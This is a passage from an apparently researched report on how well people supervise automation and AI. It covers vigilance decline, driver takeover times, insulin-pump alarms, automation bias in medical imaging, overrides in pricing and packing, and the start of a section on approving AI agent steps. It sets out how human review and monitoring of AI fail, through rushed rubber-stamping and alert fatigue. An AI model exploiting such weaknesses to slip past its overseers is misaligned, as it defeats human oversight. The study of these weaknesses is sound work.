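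On this account, attention draws on a limited pool of resources that the watcher can't refill while the signals keep coming. The evidence is that performance often declines more steeply when signals are harder to tell apart, and that lack of sleep worsens the decline. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites an experiment in which accuracy fell further when the task required people to remember locations. Helton and Russell (2015) defend a narrow version of the theory, in which people run short of particular resources for controlling attention, and reject the idea that a general store of willpower runs out.

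The rival account holds that watching demands too little. People get bored, and their attention turns to their own thoughts. This fits experiments in which people did worse at an easy task than at two tasks together, and others in which they reported more stray thoughts as the session went on. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early versions of the theory couldn't explain why people find watching tiring and stressful. Later versions based on mind-wandering can explain this. Presumably it takes effort to keep one's attention on a dull display when there are more interesting things to think about.

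A compromise known as resource-control theory assumes that the pool of attention stays the same size but that people gradually lose control over where it goes, so more of it drifts to unrelated thoughts. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* tested the theory and found that vigilance and executive control declined together. The evidence is still thin. Hemmerich and colleagues describe the correlation between the declines as relatively small, and mention another study in which control did not decline.

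The two main accounts suggest opposite ways to design supervisory work. If watching exhausts people, they need less to do, but if it bores them, they need more. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one experiment in which a moderate load prevented the decline in vigilance and another in which it did not. Breaks restore performance at least partly, and rewards improve it for a short time. Neither account gives reason to expect people to watch well for hours. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* notes that drivers whose vigilance has declined are likely to turn to something other than driving.

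### The hardest moments with the least practice

In the influential paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial process control, described vigilance as only part of a larger problem. She argued that automation can expand the human operator's problems when designers expect it to eliminate them. Designers typically automate the parts of a job they understand well and leave the rest, including abnormal situations, to the operator. The operator must therefore handle the most difficult moments but no longer gets the routine practice needed to prepare for them.

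An operator who only monitors an automated plant loses manual skill through disuse. Her general understanding of how the plant responds also fades, since people develop this mostly by acting and seeing what happens. She also lacks knowledge of the current situation. An operator who controls a plant by hand keeps in mind predictions and half-made decisions about what the process will do next. Bainbridge noted that such operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this up. An operator who has to take over suddenly from automation gets no such period, so she can act only on minimal information until she has had time to check and think.

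The blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge, who drew on Mackworth's research to argue that even a highly motivated person can watch a plant closely for only about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor the plant instead. Her argument also implies that operators need more training when automation is reliable, because they have so few chances to learn on the job.

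Bainbridge reasoned from the case of trained operators in plant control rooms. Ordinary drivers have less training and less time to take over. But many still drive by hand every day, so losing skill is probably a smaller problem for them than losing situation awareness.

### Out of the loop

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether people lose awareness of a situation when they rely on automation. They gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that advised on decisions or made them, and then let the system fail. People who had relied on more automation were slower to decide after the failure and had been less aware of the situation before it. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working through information to passively receiving it. People who had kept some control over the decisions lost less awareness.

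The experiment was one of the 18 in the meta-analysis by Onnasch and Wickens. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by the amount of automation and by the results, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. The measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
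| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Routine performance improved the most reliably. The figure for workload combines mixed results, since workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not clearly change in four. As long as nothing failed, automation therefore improved results more reliably than it made work easier.

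The trade-off became steeper when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and her co-authors suggest that choosing actions themselves keeps people familiar with the process. However, only two of the six experiments measured how people performed when they resumed the task by hand, so little evidence supports the −0.90 figure. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about complex work remain, but driving on a motorway is probably similar enough to the laboratory tasks for the trade-off to apply.

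In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) rank handover, in which a person takes over when an AI system reaches its limits, as the least demanding form of effective oversight. They consider it less demanding than finding the system's errors or working with the system to achieve better results than either could alone. But they say handover requires sufficient situation awareness, and a driver who has just been reading doesn't have it.

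### From the alert to the brake

Suppose a driver is reading a message on her phone when the car sounds a takeover request, because roadworks ahead have removed the lane markings. She has to hear the alert and recognise what it means. She looks up, puts the phone down, and moves her hands to the wheel and her feet to the pedals. She has to find out what the problem is and where the other cars are. Then she chooses between braking and steering, and acts. Researchers often measure takeover time up to the moment when the steering wheel has turned by 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by 10%.

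These steps overlap, and the physical ones can be slow. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) refers to an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the wheel than to perceive and process the alert. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites findings that the time people need to get into position hardly changes from one situation to another, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. A driver may therefore be gripping the wheel before she knows whether there is a car beside her. By Herrmann's reasoning, the steering is routine, but the orientation differs between situations.

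Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover took 2.72 seconds, but the averages for single experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out what causes such differences, they compared conditions within the same study. The last column converts their results into distance at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Change in distance |
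|---|---|---|
| A long time available instead of a short one | +1.35 s | +41 m |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | +40 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of staying alert | +1.19 s | +36 m |
| Other traffic around | +0.49 s | +15 m |
| Looking at a hands-free display | +0.29 s | +9 m |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | −17 m |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | −30 m |
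| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | −42 m |

The rows for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Age made no consistent difference, although some studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

The first row shows that drivers who have more time use more of it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver with time to spare checks her mirrors and adjusts her seat before she takes the wheel, as a careful driver should. A long takeover time can therefore be a good sign, and a very short one may mean that the driver braked or swerved in a panic. Practice also makes a large difference, which is a reason to distrust the averages. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, but a driver on the road may get her first real takeover request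 after months without one.

### How much road a takeover uses

At 30 metres per second, a 3-second takeover uses 90 metres before the driver has begun to do anything useful. How much this matters depends on the time budget, which is the time between the request and the point where the automation can no longer cope. Researchers have often used 7 seconds. Suppose that a stationary lorry is blocking the lane, that the car keeps its speed until the driver brakes, and that she can't change lanes. With 7 seconds' warning, the lorry is 210 metres away. To stop in the distance d that remains, she has to brake at v²/2d, where v is her speed:

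| Takeover time | Distance used | Distance left | Braking required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 60 m | 150 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| 3 s | 90 m | 120 m | 3.8 m/s² |
| 5 s | 150 m | 60 m | 7.5 m/s² |
| 6 s | 180 m | 30 m | 15 m/s² |

A good car on a dry road can brake at roughly 8 to 9 m/s². The driver who takes over in 3 seconds can stop safely by braking firmly, the one who takes 5 seconds needs almost all of the car's braking capacity, and the one who takes 6 seconds hits the lorry. The braking needed rises much faster than the takeover time because a slower driver has less distance left in which to stop.

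Average takeover times are a poor basis for safety because some responses are much slower than the average. In one set of takeovers without urgency, times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average also tended to have a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82. They also note that some studies excluded participants who never responded from the average. They decline to recommend a safe time budget from their data because crashes come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

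Liang and colleagues found that recommended time budgets for a takeover range from 5 to 15 seconds. From ten experiments, they calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average additional buffer of 6 seconds, which together give about 260 metres of warning at motorway speed. A longer warning is not always better, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may take a very early request for a false alarm. Older participants in one study, however, preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long the driver will need in each situation and add a buffer. The idea is sensible, but the car must detect trouble far enough ahead, and it needs more reliable measures of the driver's state than researchers have yet validated.

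Nearly all of the research took place in simulators, with only five of the 129 studies using a real car. Drivers in a simulator have less reason to hurry because they can't be hurt. Liang and colleagues contrast the simulator average with the 1.14-second average they calculated from an analysis of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. The effects in the table above probably go in the same direction on the road, but the exact times may well differ.

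### Takeovers on real roads

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) analyzes the largest recent collection of real takeovers, with 16,446 video clips from 364 drivers of cars with partial automation, which steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. Each clip covers the 10 seconds before the automation switched off and the 10 seconds after. Wang and Zhou excluded clips in which the driver took over only to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206 in which the driver continued along the road.

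These drivers usually took over without being asked. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act while the automation was still on, typically less than a tenth of a second before it switched off. The driver had noticed something, or at least preferred to drive.

Wang and Zhou then measured time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car that is 40 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 4 seconds. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing in when the driver took over. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. The median time until the conflict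 ended was about 2.1 seconds, and roughly a quarter of the conflicts lasted longer than five seconds.

The time to collision can keep falling after a takeover even when the driver has responded correctly. In the example with the lorry, it starts to rise only when the car's deceleration relative to the lorry exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the distance, or 100/40 = 2.5 m/s². The takeover is therefore not finished when the driver touches the pedal, although most experiments stop timing at that point.

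A separate review of 749 safety-critical cases found that in 43% the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. After the driver took over in these cases, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds in 40%, and 17% of the drivers braked harder than 5 m/s². Wang and Zhou can't say how often drivers fail, because every clip begins with a takeover and so the data leave out any driver who missed the danger altogether. Many recordings also came from volunteers who used openpilot, a driver-assistance system that people install in their own cars, and these drivers may know the limits of the automation better than most.

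### Watching throughout or waiting for a request

Partial automation requires the driver to watch the road the whole time and to intervene without being asked. Conditional automation lets her look away until the car requests a takeover, but she must then quickly turn from whatever she was doing back to driving.

Drivers who are supposed to be watching take over faster. Zhang and colleagues found average takeover times of 2.14 seconds for partial automation and 2.80 seconds for higher levels. Part of the difference arises because studies of conditional automation gave drivers more time to respond and more to do with their hands. After adjusting for such factors, Zhang and colleagues estimated that these times would be 1.62 and 2.15 seconds in an urgent situation. At motorway speed, a car travels about 16 metres in the additional time.

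That advantage depends on the driver still watching when something happens. Zhang and colleagues could not examine how the length of the automated drive affects takeovers, because many studies didn't report it, so the averages are a poor guide to the second hour of a journey. Vigilance research suggests that drivers watch least reliably then. Findings differ on how far attention wanders during partly automated driving. Vasta and Biondi note that some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road.

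People are therefore better at taking over after a warning, as conditional automation requires, than at watching continuously, provided that they are awake and the warning is long enough. Most drivers can return to the wheel within a few seconds of a loud alert, but few people can watch a quiet process attentively for an hour. No large experiment has compared the two demands over a long drive, so this conclusion combines two separate bodies of research. Both support it, however, and the half a second a driver gains by watching is small compared with the several seconds a good warning provides.

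Conditional automation moves the difficulty to the machine, which has to detect when it is about to fail. Wang and Zhou found that in about 30% of the rapid approaches they reviewed, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. They could not establish why. If a car has not detected the vehicle in front, that vehicle cannot trigger a takeover request, and only a driver who happens to be watching will notice it.

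### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes who use automated insulin delivery are responsible for supervising it day and night. A sensor under the skin estimates the glucose level, typically every five minutes, and a control program adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. With most systems, users still have to announce meals, because food raises glucose faster than the insulin can lower it. Otherwise they can let the program run, check their glucose trend when they want to, and respond to alarms.

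The interventions available to a woman using an automated insulin pump look as simple as a driver's. She can suspend the insulin (level 1) or give herself an extra dose (level 2). She also has far more time than a driver. If her glucose is 6.0 mmol/L and falling by 0.1 a minute, it will reach 3.9, the usual threshold for low glucose, in 21 minutes. But insulin that the pump has already delivered keeps working for several hours, so suspending the pump now will do little in that time, and she probably needs to eat some sugar instead.

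The delay also makes overrides risky. If she sees a high reading after lunch and gives herself a correction, the program may already have increased the insulin for the same reason, and the two doses together could cause a low two hours later. Schrills and Franke describe this conflict between two controllers with their industrial oven. To avoid it, she has to know what the program has done and predict what it will do, which takes much more planning than level 2 implies. Unlike a driver, who sees the effect of braking at once, an insulin user waits hours to see the effect of a dose and may have eaten or exercised in the meantime.

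Nobody could watch 288 readings a day, so the system uses alarms, as Bainbridge recommended for industrial plants. A sleeper who lies on the sensor can trigger a false low alarm, and many true alarms concern a change that the program is already correcting. At an invented but modest rate of five alarms a day, of which one requires action, a user would hear 1,825 alarms a year and could have ignored 1,460 of them. The alarms sound the same, so at night she has to wake up and look to tell which ones matter. She may develop alarm fatigue, start to silence them unread, and miss one that requires action. If she gets up for every alarm instead, she loses sleep, which in laboratory studies makes the vigilance decrement worse.

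## How well do people overrule single AI decisions when there are many to review?

Rejecting an AI output is level 1 in Herrmann's ranking and altering it is level 2, so a single override should take little effort. But reviewers often have many cases to check. In German breast screening, for example, radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

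### Five steps for each case

Suppose that an insurance reviewer checks 400 AI decisions on claims a day. For each claim she reads the case, forms her own view, compares it with the AI output, decides whether to override it, and records a reason. If this takes two minutes, the 400 claims take 13 hours and 20 minutes. A seven-hour day leaves her 63 seconds for each. With invented timings, she might save the time like this:

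| Step | With two minutes | With 63 seconds | What she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the case | 50 s | 35 s | Details in the attachments |
| Form a view | 20 s | 0 s | An opinion that doesn't depend on the AI's |
| Compare it with the AI output | 15 s | 15 s | A real comparison, since she now asks only whether the output looks plausible |
| Decide | 10 s | 10 s | Nothing |
| Record a reason | 25 s | 3 s | An explanation that colleagues could learn from |

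The reviewer can't skip the decision, because the software won't show the next claim until she decides on the current one, so she saves time on the other steps. Her log still shows 400 reviewed claims, which would satisfy a law that only requires a person to look at each one.

Forming their own view of a case is the step reviewers can most easily skip, because many interfaces don't require it. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* identified 131 sequences of interaction in the 105 studies it reviewed. People saw the case and the AI's answer together in 67 of them, and gave their own answer first in only 28. In their review of the biases that weaken oversight, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note that people are more likely to agree with an AI decision if they see it before they have made up their minds.

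Sometimes an organisation's review process leaves out the check on individual decisions. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, category managers propose price changes and pricing managers approve them in batches, which can contain thousands of products. According to *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024), the pricing managers check whether the overall discount level suits the country, but not the individual prices. This may be a sensible way to control a budget, but it can't catch an error in an individual price.

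### Errors fixed and errors created

Suppose the AI gets 8 of the 400 claims (2%) wrong. The reviewer catches 40% of these errors, so she fixes about 3. She also wrongly overturns 3% of the 392 correct outputs, which creates about 12 new errors. The company ends up with about 17 wrong decisions instead of the 8 it would have made without her, and at two minutes a claim it has paid for more than 13 hours of work.

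The reviewer is 13 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. But there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so she creates more errors than she fixes. For the two to be equal, she would have to be 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. That threshold rises as the AI gets more accurate. If the AI were wrong in 20% of cases, the same reviewer would fix 32 errors and create about 10.

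She could be more cautious. Her sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) is −0.25 + 1.88 = 1.63. If that stays the same and she overturns only 1% of the correct outputs, she will catch only 24% of the errors, so she will fix about 2 and create about 4. At this sensitivity, she does more good than harm only if she makes fewer than about two overrides a day, and so few overrides hardly justify reading 400 claims.

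This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. Leaving her wages aside, the original review is worthwhile if leaving an AI error uncorrected is more than 3.7 times as bad as overturning a correct output. A missed cancer may well be that much worse than a needless second scan. For prices or parcels, the two kinds of error are probably about equally bad. In either case, the employer has to know how often reviewers overturn correct outputs, as well as how many errors they catch.

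### Alerts in primary care

Clinical software warns doctors about risky prescriptions and reminds them of tests and vaccinations that are due. Doctors override between 49% and 96% of such alerts, according to earlier research cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). The 2017 study itself covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. The reminders came from simple rules about age, sex and diagnosis rather than a learning system, but the clinicians' task was the same as with an AI output. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

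Ancker and her co-authors tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people receive more alerts than they can sort into useful and useless ones. The other is desensitisation, in which people gradually stop responding to an alert they have seen many times. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months, which counts against desensitisation.

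The evidence for overload was mixed. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of their reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Such repeats made up about a quarter of the reminders and almost a third of the drug alerts. But clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year did not accept fewer alerts.

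On this pattern, a clinician who accepts 20% of her reminders when she gets three per visit would accept 14% when she gets four and about 10% when she gets five. The number she accepts per visit would therefore fall with each additional reminder, from 0.60 to 0.56 to 0.49. However, these figures extrapolate from differences between clinicians, and one person who gets more reminders may not change as much.

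The yearly totals are a crude measure of workload, since a doctor with many patients may have enough time for each. Still, the results suggest that an employer who wants each alert to get more attention should first remove repeated alerts. The same may apply to repeated approval prompts from an AI agent.

Ancker and colleagues could not check which alerts were right, so a low acceptance rate isn't necessarily bad. A doctor who dismisses a fourth reminder about a vaccine the patient has already refused saves time, but she may dismiss a useful reminder next to it just as quickly.

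Whether anyone reads an alert also depends on when it appears. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that popped up when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. One said that poor alerts caused no fatigue, since staff didn't rely on them. Some staff on hospital wards have disabled the alarms of wearable monitors. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found that the alerts had mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies.

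### Reading images with an AI suggestion

Clinicians who dismiss most alerts reject outputs too readily. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to accept outputs too readily, and it can cause two kinds of error. A radiologist makes an error of omission if she overlooks a tumour because the system didn't mark it, and an error of commission if she reports a tumour that isn't there because the system marked one.

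An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as the clearest experimental estimate, shows how strong the bias can be. In it, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong:

| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
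|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. The exact figures don't apply to hospitals, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of them wrong in the main part of the test. An AI system in routine use should be wrong much less often, but that might make readers even less suspicious of its suggestions.

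The bias was much smaller in an experiment with a real AI system and 28 pathology experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked the experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but they also abandoned a correct first answer for a wrong AI estimate at a rate of about 7%. An earlier review of other medical fields had found rates of 6% to 11%. This experiment and the previous one measure different things, since the 7% covers only cases in which the expert's unaided answer was right.

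Such experiments can also measure how far people move towards a suggestion. The weight of advice is (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate). If a pathologist first estimates 30% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40%, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. People generally move about 0.3 of the way towards advice, but family doctors who saw an AI's assessment of cancer risk moved 0.54 of the way. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate.

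Averaging the expert's estimate with the AI's is reasonable if the two are independent and about equally good, but not if the AI is badly wrong and the expert doesn't notice. Under time pressure, the experts gave the AI more weight. They didn't abandon correct answers more often, but when they abandoned one, their final answer was further from the truth than it was without time pressure. A supervisor who only counts mistakes would therefore underestimate the harm of a faster pace.

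Experts relied on the AI less if they had more experience or had been more confident when working alone, but those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence in a finished decision is therefore poor evidence that she checked it independently.

### Do doctors lose the skill to overrule?

A doctor who wants to correct an AI system has to be able to do its task herself. In a colonoscopy, she examines the bowel with a camera while the AI marks possible polyps on the screen. She can easily ignore a false mark, but if the AI misses a polyp, she has to find it herself. She may get worse at this if she usually works with the AI.

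*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reported signs that doctors at four centres in Poland lost skill after they began working with AI. The centres introduced an AI system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, in roughly the three months before and after the introduction. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before the introduction, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the introduction.

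The study did not randomize doctors between the two periods, so something else may have changed. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) added that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for polyps. If busier doctors withdrew it faster, they spent less time looking, and their skill may not have declined.

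A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
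| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically clear change was that inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did no better or worse after the AI period than before it. For the experienced doctors, who are closest to the Polish group, the odds were 7% lower after the AI period, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate of 31% lower is outside this range, but its own confidence interval is wide and overlaps with this one.

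The trials also differ in what they measured and how the doctors used AI. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, and the study counted adenomas, which need a laboratory diagnosis. In Norway, each doctor used AI for a single block of examinations, typically about 100 for the inexperienced doctors. Neither study covers doctors who have used AI for many years. Some evidence points in the opposite direction. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better in their own colonoscopies, although they studied only six. Of the two larger studies, the Norwegian trial is better designed, because the researchers planned the comparison in advance and followed the same doctors through all three periods. Its results make a rapid, general loss of skill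 less likely, but a slow one remains possible.

AI also helps doctors unevenly while they are using it. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. But a trial at her own hospital found no significant difference, and the unit did not keep the system. The Danish trial *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* found a clear gain only among experts, while the Norwegian trial found one only among inexperienced doctors.

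### People with AI against AI alone

Most of these studies compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't. An employer considering human review needs a different comparison, between the AI with a reviewer and the AI alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined experiments on both comparisons in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), with 370 effect sizes. Most of the AI systems were older, non-generative ones. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse the studies. It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

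Both analyses express results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a normal curve, a g of +0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. A g of −0.35 means that the average combination of person and AI does better than only about 36% of the results from whichever of the two is stronger alone. So on average, people do better with AI than without it, but the combination does worse than the stronger of the two alone. When the AI is the stronger one, people must be rejecting some of its good outputs or making them worse in some other way.

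The negative result has held up with newer AI, but it comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the 2026 analysis, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results also vary widely between experiments, so the average is a weak guide to any particular job. The "better of the two" is a demanding standard, because an employer doesn't always know in advance whether the person or the AI will do better.

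Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. This association may have other causes, but the division of work could explain it. A person who handles a part that the AI does badly has fewer chances to spoil a correct output than a person who repeats the AI's work on every case.

### Prices and parcels

The effect of overrides is easier to judge in shops and warehouses than in medicine because it can be measured in money or minutes. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, although they increased profits for products whose sales were still growing. The losses came from products that were mature or in decline.

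This is likely because a new part has little sales history, so a merchant who talks to garages may know more about future demand than the tool can infer. Once a part has sold for years, the data probably contain most of what she knows, so her overrides mainly add her own errors.

At Zalando, an algorithm sets prices unless a category manager intervenes. Managers intervened on about 7% of daily prices, which accounted for 15% of revenue. They follow fashion closely and can notice a trend before it appears in the sales figures. But they have an average of 39,000 products to watch in each category, and they set the same discount in every country even though demand differs, while the algorithm can set a separate discount for each country.

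Huelden and colleagues tested the managers' interventions by randomly blocking some of them. The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. It blocked only interventions that were predicted to do badly, based on the company software's profit margin predictions for the manager's price and the AI's price. Blocking these increased profits. The second experiment covered 650,000 products in 8 countries and blocked every intervention for the selected products. This reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profits, because good and bad interventions roughly cancelled out. The interventions that were predicted to do well increased profits.

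Some overrides can therefore be worth keeping even when the average effect of all overrides is zero. Software that predicts which overrides will fail could block those and allow the rest, although it might also block a manager who has noticed something not yet in the data. In the first experiment, at least, the predictions were good enough to make money.

Warehouse workers sometimes override software to avoid effort. Packers at the Chinese company Alibaba get instructions from software on which box to use and how to arrange the items in it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that this increased packing time. Some departed because they had better information, such as seeing that a coat folds smaller than its listed size. Others took a larger box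 because the instructions were too complicated or fiddly to follow exactly.

The researchers then changed the algorithm to predict when a packer was likely to switch to a larger box and adjust the instructions in advance. In a randomised experiment, packers switched boxes for 23.8% of the targeted packages, compared with 29.5% under the old algorithm, and packed them 4.5% faster on average. Herrmann's ranking compares the effort of different interventions, but a packer is choosing between intervening and following the instruction. If following the instruction is harder than ignoring it, a high override rate may be poor evidence of whether the algorithm's answers are right.

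### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse need investigation. Starting in August 2016, they saw a risk score of 1 to 20, calculated from public records. The software marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one. The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed false zeros into the calculation and given some families the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked what the workers had done.

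The workers had noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. The investigations supported their judgment. The agency opened a case or provided services for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, but for only 15% of the other investigated families in the same range.

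They were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory and 57% of those marked only because of the fault. The difference is in the right direction but small. A worrying phone call can reveal that a low score is wrong, but it is probably harder to tell from a call that a child is safe. Needing a supervisor's approval may also have discouraged overrides.

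De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. They heard the call, which the score did not take into account. They had the access and time to look up the original records, which still showed the missing history. They had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed, so they didn't depend on it to form a view. People hired later may lack that experience. The tool gave them a number without an explanation. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault sooner, or persuaded the workers that they didn't need to open the records.

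The study examined past decisions, so it can't separate these reasons, and the recalculated score is itself only a prediction. But the study shows trained people correcting a real system under working conditions, which few experiments do.

More information helps people only if they use it well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, describes a study of 62 judges in which some made better decisions than the algorithm. Adding more information about the case to a statistical model improved its predictions of these judges' decisions, but made its predictions less accurate for the judges who did worse than the algorithm. Apparently, only the better judges were responding to details that mattered.

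Overrides therefore help when the person knows something relevant that the system doesn't and has enough time to use it. If the insurance reviewer can phone claimants, she might catch 80% of the AI's errors and overturn only 0.5% of its correct outputs. Over all 400 claims, she would fix about 6 errors and create 2. But at ten minutes per claim, the work would take almost 67 hours, and she can check only 42 claims in a seven-hour day. A random 42 would contain fewer than one error on average. If a filter can pick 42 claims that include six of the eight errors, she will fix about five and wrongly overturn hardly any correct outputs.

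## What happens when people must approve each step of an AI agent?

An AI agent may ask the user to approve each small step of a task, such as opening a file, running a command or sending a message. Such an agent combines the two kinds of process in Herrmann's ranking. It runs until it finishes or someone stops it, like a moving car, and each request for approval is a separate case, like a claim in a reviewer's queue. The user may therefore have to watch for trouble while making dozens of small decisions within half an hour.

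Most of the evidence comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's AI model Claude, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the almost one million agent actions sampled. Programmers can check much of an agent's work by running the program, so agents may be harder to supervise in law, medicine or finance.

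### Four points of intervention

Suppose that a shop owner asks an agent to move her customer list from a spreadsheet to a database. She can intervene at four points. The last column is a rough match with Herrmann's levels:

| Point | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | She adds a step that makes a backup first | 2, or 1 if she simply rejects the plan |
| Each action | She refuses a command that would delete the old spreadsheet | 1 |
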